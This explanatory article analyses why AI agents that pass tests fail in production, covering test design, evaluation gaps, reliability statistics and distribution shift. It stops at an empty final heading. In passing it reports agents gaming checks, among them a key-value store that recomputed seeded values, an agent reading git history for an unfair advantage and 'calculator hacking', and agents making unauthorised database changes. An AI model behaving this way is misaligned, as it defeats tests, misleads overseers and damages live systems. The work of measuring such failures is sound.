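# Why AI agents fail in production after passing tests: unfamiliar inputs and tool failures

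## Agents, tools, and what a test assumes

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results until the task is done. A tool is any outside function or service the agent can call, such as a database, a web service, a file system or a shell. Companies use agents to write software, research questions and answer customers, and most test them before release. Some agents pass every test and then fail in production, where real users rely on them and wrong actions on live systems have consequences.

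Engineers usually give two reasons why agents fail in production after passing tests. One is that production inputs differ from the test inputs. The other is that tools fail in ways the tests never reproduced, and one error then spreads through the rest of the task. In both explanations, the tests don't match production conditions, so to judge them we need to know how an agent works and what its tests contain.

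### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow the same basic pattern. The harness, the software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message.

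A single request can set off hundreds of calls. Because each result stays in the prompt, a long task can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. When the history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

An online shop might have a customer-service agent with three tools: one looks up an order, one retrieves the refund policy and one issues a refund through a payment service. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The model requests the order record, and the harness queries the database and adds the result to the prompt. The record shows one $40 kettle, delivered six days ago. The model then requests the policy, which allows refunds for damaged goods within 30 days and lets the agent approve refunds of up to $100. The model requests the refund, the payment service returns a success code,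 and the model tells the customer that the money is on its way. The whole sequence from the first input to the final answer, including every tool call, is one run.

The model's only information about the database and the payment service is the text that the harness passes back. If the lookup had returned another customer's order or last week's copy of the record, the model could have checked it only against what was already in the prompt. The wrong record would also have stayed in the prompt for every later decision.

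### What a test of an agent contains

A test has to supply everything the shop would otherwise supply. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test case with specified inputs and success criteria. For the refund agent, one task might be the cracked kettle, and another might be a customer who asks for a refund three months after the deadline.

Each run also needs a starting state, here a database of invented customers and orders. Anthropic recommends starting each run in a clean environment, because leftovers from one run can distort the next. In some of its internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the record of code changes) from previous attempts.

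The tools in a test can be real, or they can be mocks, which return prepared answers. A developer might let the agent query a copy of the order database but would probably mock the payment service so that the agent can't send real money. In tests of conversational agents, the customer is usually simulated too, often by a second language model.

Finally, a grader scores the run. It can examine the transcript (the full record of messages and tool calls) or the outcome (the state of the environment at the end). These can conflict, as when an agent says it has booked a flight but the database has no reservation. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent handles a refund. One grader checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. A language model judges whether the agent's explanation was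 clear and based on the retrieved policy.

A developer chooses each of these parts, and with each choice assumes something about what customers write, what tools return or what a satisfactory ending looks like. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match real usage.

### From a passed test to acceptable behaviour

Computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed a notation for these assumptions in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The notation's six symbols apply to the refund agent as follows.

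| Symbol | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| I, intent | What the responsible people want the deployed behaviour to be | Customers with a valid claim receive the right amount, once |
| R, requirements | The written constraints, a partial record of I | The refund policy and the success criteria of the test tasks |
| W, real world | Everything the system meets in use | Actual customers, the live order database, the real payment service |
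| M, environment model | The conditions a test assumes or reproduces | Invented orders, simulated customers, a mock payment service |
| P, implementation | The code and configuration under test | The language model, its instructions, the harness and the tools' definitions |
| E, evaluator | The procedure that accepts or rejects P | The test runner and its graders |

An environment model is not a language model. Developers revise P until E(P, R, M) = pass. A pass is evidence that P satisfies R under M. But the shop needs P to satisfy I in W, and the inference from one to the other can fail in three places.

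The *requirement gap* is the difference between R and I. The written requirements may omit something, state it ambiguously, contradict themselves or fall out of date. The *model gap* is the difference between M and W, and it matters when M omits or misrepresents a condition that determines whether the deployed system behaves acceptably. The narrower *evaluation gap* occurs when E accepts P even though P violates R under conditions that M already includes.

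τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, contained a good specimen of the evaluation gap. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returned nothing but empty responses and found that it passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of those tasks involve a request that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to recognise the problem and refuse, but the benchmark counted silence as success. The rule was in R and the situation was in M, so the fault lay in the grading. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a 2026 successor from the company behind the benchmark, corrected many of the original tasks and tightened their grading criteria.

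Better checking can, in principle, close an evaluation gap. For a fixed R and M, a sound formal proof covers every execution that M admits, and engineers have produced such proofs for real systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4. The proof does not close the other two gaps. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that those are closed in an open, changing world. Intent is partly tacit, and people revise it when they see a system behave in ways they had not considered. Adding detail to M still leaves open whether the larger M is faithful.

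They do allow exceptions for tightly bounded problems. An 8-bit adder has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, M can represent all of them, and R can specify each correct sum exactly. Even then, the certificate covers only the arithmetic, not timing, power consumption or heat.

Much of this is old. Pamela Zave traces her work with Michael Jackson on requirements, specifications and knowledge of the environment back to the early 1990s. A second paper on agent-built software, *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), also concludes that verification alone cannot close the requirement and model gaps, and it assigns the first to human approval and the second to evidence from running systems. (It uses "evaluation gap" in a different sense, for the distance between the tests and the specification.)

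### The store that did not store

Krentsel and colleagues take their central example from an earlier experiment involving some of the same researchers. For *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline in which coding agents write key-value stores and repeatedly revise them for speed. A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request.

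In one run, after about a dozen revisions without progress, throughput jumped roughly sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a pseudo-random generator in the part that handled reads. The benchmark computed each test value from its key and a small seed by a fixed rule. The agent's store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key instead of the value, and recomputed the value on each read. This saved enough space for the entire workload to fit in memory. Every read returned the bytes that the benchmark had written, so the correctness checks passed.

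Krentsel and colleagues find a requirement gap in this case, because the specification did not require the store to preserve whatever values its clients supply. They also find a model gap, because the benchmark supplied only predictable values, while real clients supply arbitrary ones.

The predictable test values and the missing storage requirement in R needed separate fixes. With unpredictable values, the store could not have recomputed the data, but R would still not have required it to store anything, and an agent under pressure to go faster could have looked for another way to avoid doing so. Such shortcuts appeared in the same experiments. When Liu and colleagues ran the coding agent Claude Code without their pipeline's safeguards, one of the stores it wrote truncated values to a fixed size. Adding the storage requirement to R without changing the benchmark would have left the values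 predictable, and a check that only compares returned bytes would still have accepted the store. A formal proof against the original R and M might well have succeeded too, since the store did return the right bytes under those conditions.

The diagnosis of a requirement gap is debatable. Liu and colleagues' sample specification already requires that a read return the last value written. If that requirement is taken literally and applied to every possible value, it rules out the seed trick, which would leave little besides a model gap. The two gaps are distinct on either reading, but how much of a failure belongs to each depends on how one interprets the written requirements. Refund policies present the same difficulty.

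Another shortcut from the same experiments is a clearer example of a model gap. Liu and colleagues tested stores on recorded traffic from Meta's caching system, in which the keys happened to be densely packed whole numbers. One store used each key as a position in an array, which was fast and correct on this recording. With text keys or widely spaced numbers, entries would have collided and the store would have silently returned wrong data. The recording came from a production system, which shows that real test data does not by itself make M representative.

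### Unfamiliar inputs and tool failures as model gaps

Krentsel and colleagues wrote their framework for software that agents build, where P is an ordinary program. Applying it to the refund agent, which is itself under test, is a modest extension. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, already treats the delivered product as a harness plus a language model, to be judged on cases that nobody has written down yet.

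A language model samples its output, so the same agent may satisfy a requirement on one run and violate it on the next. The question becomes how often P satisfies R, and a proof like the one for seL4 is hard to imagine for the agent as a whole. A refund agent answering a customer is also not searching for weaknesses in its test suite, whereas the key-value store came from an automated search for the highest score. The refund agent's developers may still fit it to the tests, to a lesser degree, if they keep rewriting its instructions until the same 50 tasks pass.

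Krentsel and colleagues list inputs, workloads, timing, failures and external services among the conditions that belong in M. That list covers both of the usual explanations for production failures. Distribution shift, a difference between the mix of inputs in tests and in use, is a model gap on the input side. Lorica (2026) makes this connection in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, writing that tests built from carefully written requests may not show how an agent copes with vague instructions or missing information. The shop's simulated customers might all give an order number and describe a single problem, while a real customer may write from a different email address about two orders, one of them a gift.

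M's assumptions about external services determine which tool failures a test covers. Krentsel and colleagues mention a test stand-in that ignores rate limits, which cap how many requests a service will accept. Similarly, the shop's mock payment service might answer every call immediately with a success code. The live service may fail visibly, by returning an explicit error, or silently, by reporting success with wrong, stale or incomplete data. If M includes neither kind of failure, passing the test is no evidence that the agent can handle them, however good the graders are.

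M can also be right at test time and become wrong later. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish a *false acceptance*, where E passes a system that would violate I under some relevant condition in W, from *deployment misbehaviour*, where people reject what the system does in use. Each can occur without the other. Their example of misbehaviour without a false acceptance is a program that runs correctly until a driver update reduces the memory available to it. Similarly, a refund agent that passed a fair test in March could misbehave in June because a payment provider changed the format of its replies.

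Some of these failures involve gaps in R as well as M. Krentsel and colleagues describe a stakeholder who recognises the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. M was too narrow to include such a request, and R had no rule for it. Tool failures raise the same problem. A developer can add a timeout to the mock payment service in an afternoon, but R must also specify whether the agent should then try again, check if the first payment went through or hand the customer to a person. Until someone at the shop decides, the grader has no rule for checking the agent's response.

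## What a passed test shows when nothing changes

Suppose the model gap were zero, so that the refund agent's test customers write what real customers write, in the same proportions, the test tools behave exactly like the live ones, and the grader makes no mistakes. An agent that passes will probably still fail some customers after release, because the test covers only a sample of its behaviour, usually a small one. Before the shop blames unfamiliar inputs or broken tools for a failure, it needs to know how many failures to expect without either.

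### Run-to-run variation

Because a language model samples its output, two runs from the same starting state can diverge at the first sentence. In one refund run, the agent might ask the customer for a photo of the kettle, while in another it looks up the order first. From then on, the prompts in the two runs contain different text.

Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but some variation remains even at zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from real software projects, using three models and two harnesses. When they scored an agent from one run per task, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If a new version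 of an agent scores two or three points higher, the gain may be noise.

### Average success and pass^k

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability 0.9 on each independent run, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. The same multiplication applies to the steps inside a single run. When Sierra's researchers published τ-bench, they gave the name pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") to the chance that all k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks.

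This measure is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits programming problems, where unit tests can identify an attempt that works. The refund agent gets only one attempt per customer, so a later success doesn't help a customer it has already mishandled.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes and computes C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With three successes in four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.5.

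An agent that averages a 0.9 success rate over many tasks can have a pass^8 anywhere from 0.43 to 0.9. It is 0.43 if every task is equally hard, and 0.9 if the agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Real agents fall in between. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites results from τ-bench's retail tasks in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs and had a pass^8 of 25%. If the tasks had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

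Newer models show the same clustering. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of 507 simulated business tasks 20 times per model. The tasks include order changes, refunds and insurance claims. A run passes only if the database ends in the right state with no unwanted changes. All runs of a task start from the same state with the same tools, so any variation between them comes from the model and the simulated customer. The last column below is pass^20 divided by the average.

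| Model | Average success, single run | All 20 runs succeed (pass^20) | Share of passing runs that came from tasks the model never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

A randomly chosen passing run of Kimi-K3 has a 69% chance of coming from a task that the model failed at least once in its other 19 attempts, although nothing about the task had changed. For Claude Opus 5, which had the highest average success rate of the models tested, the chance is 29%. The two models are nine points apart on average success, but a single pass by Claude Opus 5 is much better evidence that the model can pass the same task consistently.

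*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never. By that scheme, Qwen3.8-27B solved about 11% of Li and colleagues' tasks every time and failed another 11% every time. It succeeded in about 52% of runs on the remaining 78%, so a single run on one of these tasks was, on average, about as likely to fail as to pass.

### The rule of three

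Now suppose that the refund agent passes every test. If it fails each run independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the failure rate were above 3/n, n tests would have turned up at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". In "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred", Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged fellow surgeons to use it, because some were claiming zero mortality for their series of keyhole operations. They recommend the approximation for n above 30. After five runs without a failure, 3/n gives an upper limit of 60%, while the exact formula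 gives 45%.

The bound for 300 clean tests is 1%. An agent that fails 1% of its runs would pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty. If the shop handles 10,000 runs a day, a 1% failure rate means 100 failures a day, starting on the first day, with no change in the customers or the tools. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the shop would need about 30,000 clean tests.

An agent that never fails would also produce 300 clean runs, so the bound is not a best estimate. Any single best guess depends on a convention. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) adds half a failure and half a success to the observed counts, which here would give a failure rate of 0.17%, or 17 failures a day. Adding one of each would give 33 a day. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such conventions can give conflicting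 advice when nobody has yet observed a failure, and that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds makes the estimate even more pessimistic. Suppose the shop's requests are split evenly among ten kinds and the agent passes 300 tests of each. Averaging the ten separate bounds gives 1%, but pooling all 3,000 passes gives a bound of about 0.1%.

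### What the bound depends on

The calculation assumes independent runs. A developer might reach 300 by running 30 tasks ten times each, but the ten runs of one task mostly give information about that task. Suppose the agent always fails on 5% of the kinds of request that customers send. The chance that 30 randomly chosen tasks include none of them is 0.95^30, or 21%, and in that case all 300 runs pass. The agent would then fail 500 times a day in production, five times what the 1% bound allows. For new kinds of request, the sample size is 30 and the bound is about 10%. Li and colleagues handle this by keeping all 20 runs of a task together when they calculate confidence intervals.

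The calculation can also be wrong if the developer decides when to stop testing based on the results. An agent that fails 7% of runs has about a 3% chance of passing 50 tests in a row, so a clean result on the first attempt would be good evidence against a failure rate that high. But if the developer reruns the suite until it produces a clean result, the same agent has a 24% chance of producing one within ten attempts. The final report shows 50 passes in both cases. Rewriting the agent's instructions between attempts makes the result even harder to interpret.

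The bound also requires the tests to be a representative sample of production requests. Three hundred passed tests of single-item refunds put no limit on the failure rate for gifts or split orders. If the test set contains every kind of request but in the wrong proportions, developers can reweight the results to match the production mix. Reweighting can't estimate the failure rate for a kind of request that nobody tested.

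### Damage that a single test misses

An agent that fails a task may leave the database untouched, or it may delete a record or make an unauthorised change. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) studies how consistently agents cause such damage. Its benchmark, AgentRelBench, runs agents in a simulated company's customer-service and IT systems. Each run starts with a fresh database. Software compares the database's full contents before and after the run, without using a language model, and counts any change outside the task's permitted list as damage. The experiment covered nine models, 20 tasks and 2,128 runs, usually 8 or 16 per model on each task.

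One task is to reopen an incident ticket and advance a planned system change. The change requires approval from an advisory board, and the records contain none, so the agent should reopen the ticket and stop. All six model families did damage on this task. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 12 of 16 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 16.

No model did damage on any task in every run, so a single test could miss a damaging pair of model and task. Among the four development models, which Khurdi used while designing the experiment, 13 pairs produced damage, and a single run of such a pair was clean 80% of the time. For three held-out models, which had no contact with the instrument until the final campaign, the figure was 57.5%. That figure rests on only five pairs, below the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set in advance, and it drops to 49.4% if each pair is weighted by its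 number of damaging runs. Khurdi still points readers to the held-out figure if they want the one less affected by the study's design, because the development models were also used to calibrate the tasks.

Neither percentage estimates how often deployed agents behave this way. Khurdi planned the suite so that 16 of the 20 tasks would probably produce intermediate rates of damage, because tasks that are always safe or always harmful could not have answered the question. None of the five held-out pairs always caused damage, but that small sample leaves an upper bound of 45% on the share of damaging pairs that always do. The paper's title is true only of damage. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, failed a price-updating task in all eight runs without harming anything.

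The sampling arithmetic applies to any agent. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on the approval task in about 0.16 of runs, so one test has an 84% chance of missing it. Four tests are still slightly more likely than not to all miss it. A tester needs 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once, because 18 is the smallest k for which 0.84^k is below 0.05. The rule of three gives a similar estimate of 3/0.16, or about 19. The damage rate comes from only 32 runs and has a 95% interval of 5% to 33%, so the number of tests needed could be anywhere from 8 to about 55.

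A handful of runs may reveal damage without measuring its rate. Qwen3-32B did damage on the approval task in 3 of its first 8 runs and then in 1 of 16. Llama 3.3 70B also began with 3 of 8, and went on to 12 of 16. (Differences in how the models were hosted may explain part of this.)

Khurdi concludes that testing before deployment cannot certify an agent that takes actions, and that safeguards should apply when a run commits a change. The case for such safeguards is good, but the first conclusion is too broad. Most companies can afford eighteen runs of one task, and those runs would probably have exposed this problem, though no finite number of tests can bring the upper bound to zero.

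Extra runs don't help, however, if the grader can't recognise the failure. The simulated company came with its own checks, which on the approval task covered the ticket and the status of the planned change. The held-out models did damage on that task in 20 runs. In 18 of them, they left the status alone but altered something else, such as the change's description or implementation plan, and the original checks passed all 18. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed those checks in all 32 of its runs, so the rule of three would have put its failure rate below about 9%. But it had done damage in four of those runs, or 12.5%.

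### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Repeating a test becomes impractical as failures get rarer. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, a tester needs about 300,000 runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to extrapolate from a few hundred queries instead.

They first estimate, for each test query, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can sample the same query many times, or calculate the model's probability of giving one particular answer. A query that produced a harmless answer on its only test may still have a 0.001 probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. They then base the forecast on the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. A test set of 1,000 queries gives estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000), but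 they have to extrapolate to estimate Q(100,000).

For that step, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores, the log of the share S of queries scoring above ψ should follow a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

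In tests of dangerous chemical and biological requests, the method used 900 queries to forecast the probability of failure for the riskiest query among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all settings for that measure, 72% were that close, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an ordinary test of 900 queries might have recorded no failures.

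Failures can occur even when every request is low-risk. If each of 10,000 independent daily requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure that day is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so they account only for a change in scale. Jones and colleagues validated them on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test set, using written answers and multiple-choice questions. The experiments did not include agents that call tools over many steps.

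The later paper *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) improves the estimate for each query. It samples from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, and the paper tests it only on single questions. The paper also shows that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly increase the risk. For one request, the riskiest of 25 paraphrases raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A test task with one fixed wording may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will handle the same request when other customers word it differently.

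*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates rare risks without access to a model's internals, and applies its method to extreme resource consumption in 12 models. Producing realistic examples of rare failures remains difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for doing this on behaviours simple enough to define by a text pattern, and found that no method was both efficient and faithful to what the model would produce.

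Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, checked forecasts against real deployments. They took conversations from an existing ChatGPT model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had the next model write the reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to forecast the rate after the new model's release. Across 60 comparisons, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the rate observed later.

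Even with about 700,000 samples, Williams and colleagues could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, or about 20 times in the sample. The rule of three would give a limit nearly seven times lower, but it applies only if the tester recognises the first instance. Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only after ten instances.

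### When a production failure is evidence of a change

Production failures are evidence that conditions have changed since testing only when they are more frequent than the test results made plausible. Suppose the shop's agent passes 300 tests without a failure, then fails 60 times in its first 10,000 live runs. An agent with a constant failure rate of 0.6% would pass 300 tests in a row about one time in six, so the shop has little reason yet to suspect that its customers' requests or its tools have changed. If the agent instead failed 300 times, the shop would have reason to suspect a change, because an agent with a constant failure rate of 3% would pass all 300 tests only about once in 10,000 attempts.

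A single incident can't meet that standard, but the developer can rerun the failed request many times under the original test conditions. If it fails there at a similar rate, the original test had too few runs. If it passes 50 times in the test but keeps failing in production, the test and production conditions differ in some way. For a whole suite, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses paired statistical tests, which compare results on the same tasks in two settings to determine whether more tasks changed from reliable to unreliable than chance would explain.

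The baseline may also change during a deployment. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than between models, although updates to the models' standing instructions may account for some of that. A rise in misbehaviour over one week is weak evidence of a lasting change if the rate ordinarily varies by as much from week to week.

Their largest error on GPT-5.4 was well outside that range. They forecast 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, they fed GPT-5.4's production conversations back through the test system, which removed any difference in what users wrote. Most of the error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the test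 system and the live one. Without those differences, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

A production rate that matches the baseline does not prove that nothing has changed. In some of Williams and colleagues' forecasts, the error from changed inputs and the error from the test system had opposite signs and partly cancelled each other out.

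## Distribution shift: when production inputs differ from test inputs

An agent's failure rate can rise after release even if its model, instructions and tools have not changed since testing. A different mix of customer requests is enough to raise it. Statisticians worked out the theory long before language models, for simpler systems that learn from one set of data and make predictions on another.

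Let x be the input, which for the refund agent is the customer's message together with the records it concerns. Let y be the correct outcome, such as a refund, a refusal or a transfer to a person. Test cases follow one joint probability distribution, P_test(x, y), and production cases follow another, P_prod(x, y). (P now stands for probability, not for the implementation.) Distribution shift means that

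P_test(x, y) ≠ P_prod(x, y).

Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) named this problem "dataset shift" in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. They compare a model's training data with the data it processes later, but the definition applies equally well to an agent's tests and its production traffic.

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

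Each of the standard kinds of shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | The correct outcome for a given input | After Christmas, more customers write about several orders at once |
| Label shift | P(y), the mix of correct outcomes | The inputs that go with a given outcome | A faulty batch of kettles raises the share of claims that deserve a refund |
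| Concept shift | The correct outcome for a given input | P(x), the mix of inputs | The shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14 |

The term covariate shift comes from *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) treated what researchers now call label shift. Concept shift is the oldest of the three in this literature, and Widmer and Kubat were studying it by the mid-1990s in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*. Researchers have used the terms inconsistently ever since. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected published definitions of covariate shift, one of which required P(y | x) to change, the opposite of the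 usual meaning. The table follows the definitions proposed in that paper.

They also link each kind of shift to a direction of cause and effect. They apply covariate shift to problems where the input determines the outcome, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift to problems where the outcome produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. The refund agent faces both kinds of problem. The delivery date and the policy determine whether a claim is in time, while a defect in the kettle causes the complaint.

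### When the same message means something else

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates label shift with an imaginary model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. The model finds pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. The disease looks the same in both months, but a cough is stronger evidence of it during an outbreak.

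A faulty batch of kettles has a similar effect. Suppose half the customers with a defective kettle write only that it "won't switch on", as do a quarter of those whose kettle only needs a reset. If 20% of complaints in the tests come from defective kettles, the message indicates a defect one time in three. If the faulty batch raises that share to 60% in production, the message indicates a defect three times in four. An agent instructed to treat the message as a reset problem would go from being usually right to usually wrong.

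Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate the new mix of outcomes without knowing the correct outcome of any production case. Under label shift, the agent's error rates for each correct outcome stay the same as in the tests. Suppose it refunds 95% of valid claims and 10% of invalid ones. If v is the share of valid claims in production, the agent will refund 0.95v + 0.10(1 − v) of all claims. If the logs show refunds on 78% of claims, then v = 0.8. But a broken order lookup could also push refunds up to 78%, and the equation would then give a wrong answer with no warning. Lipton and colleagues point out that estimating the new mix is impossible without some assumption about how the joint distribution has changed.

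Concept shift damages a test suite more because it makes the suite's expected answers wrong. Once the refund window shrinks to 14 days, the agent should refuse a customer whose cracked kettle arrived 20 days ago, but an agent that still issues the refund passes every old test.

Whether a new policy counts as concept shift depends on what x includes. Widmer and Kubat attribute changing concepts to a hidden context, which affects the right answer but is missing from the input. If a developer wrote the 30-day rule into the agent's instructions and nobody updates them, the new policy is a hidden context. If the agent instead retrieves the current policy on every run, the policy text is part of x. The correct outcome for any given x then stays the same, so the change is a covariate shift. This is better for the shop because the agent has the information it needs, but no test has yet shown that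 it applies a 14-day rule correctly.

Different kinds of shift can also happen at once. A new line of garden furniture might bring unfamiliar requests and its own refund rules in the same week, which changes both P(x) and P(y | x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such combinations were rarer than the pure kinds and "impossible to solve". They are probably not rarer in business, because businesses often change their products and rules together. "Impossible to solve" applies to classifiers that have to adapt using old data, whereas the shop can write new tests.

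### Reweighting old test results

Under covariate shift, old test results can still predict success in production. Let s(x) be the probability that the agent succeeds on input x. Its average success in production is

S_prod = Σ P_prod(x) · s(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by P_test(x) gives

S_prod = Σ P_test(x) · w(x) · s(x), with w(x) = P_prod(x) / P_test(x).

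The second sum is an average over test inputs, so a developer can estimate it from existing test results. The developer weights each result by w(x), its input's frequency in production divided by its frequency in the tests. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

The identity holds only if s(x) is the same in both settings, so it fails if the right answers, the tools or the agent have changed. It also requires P_test(x) to be above zero wherever P_prod(x) is. Shimodaira used such weights to fit models. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) proved a version for cross-validation in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*. Cross-validation estimates a model's error by repeatedly setting aside part of its training data as a test. Their proof covers any measure of error, including pass or fail.

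Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 98% of simple requests and 70% of complex ones, and the test suite has 900 simple and 100 complex tasks. The agent passes 882 + 70 = 952 of the 1,000, or 95.2%. In production, 60% of requests are simple and 40% complex. The weights are 0.60/0.90 = 2/3 for simple tasks and 0.40/0.10 = 4 for complex ones, so expected success is

(2/3 × 882 + 4 × 70) / 1,000 = (588 + 280) / 1,000 = 86.8%.

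The agent handles each kind of request as well as before, but its overall failure rate has risen from 4.8% to 13.2%. At 10,000 runs a day, that is 840 more daily failures.

In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Amos Storkey calls this pattern source component shift. The data come from several sources whose proportions change, as when a retailer's stock comes from several factories and the supply chain varies. Storkey separates it from covariate shift because the source of a case may be hidden. If the developer can tell a simple request from a complex one by reading it, the ordinary weights are enough.

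A change in the mix of requests can also reverse which agent scores higher. A second agent that succeeds on 95% of simple requests and 85% of complex ones scores 94.0% on the test suite, below the first agent, but 91.0% at the production mix, well above it. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports unstable rankings from a competition that drew 149 teams building industrial agents. On planning tasks, the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams had a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean the same order. On execution tasks the correlation was −0.13, although with only 13 teams the true value could be anywhere between about −0.64 and 0.45. A different mix of tasks may not be the whole explanation, since the 20 planning teams had only eight distinct public scores.

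Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. In the refund example, there are only 100 complex tests, and each now counts six times as much as a simple one, so the 95% margin of error grows from about 1.2 percentage points to 3.6. If the shop expects 40% of its requests to be complex, it would do better to add tests of complex requests than to rely on heavy weights.

The categories also have to be narrow enough, because the 70% success rate on complex requests is itself an average. Suppose half the complex tests are split orders, where the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and half are disputed deliveries, where it succeeds 50% of the time. If disputes make up 80% of complex requests in production, the success rate on complex requests falls to 58% and the overall rate to 82.0%. A prediction weighted only by "simple" and "complex" would still be 86.8%.

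Free text has no obvious categories to count. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) treat changes in what users write as covariate shift. They convert prompts into lists of numbers and compare sets of prompts from different times, user groups and regions. A shop can use a single score for the distance between two sets of prompts to detect that its customers' requests have changed, but the score does not provide a weight for each test.

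### Requests that no test contains

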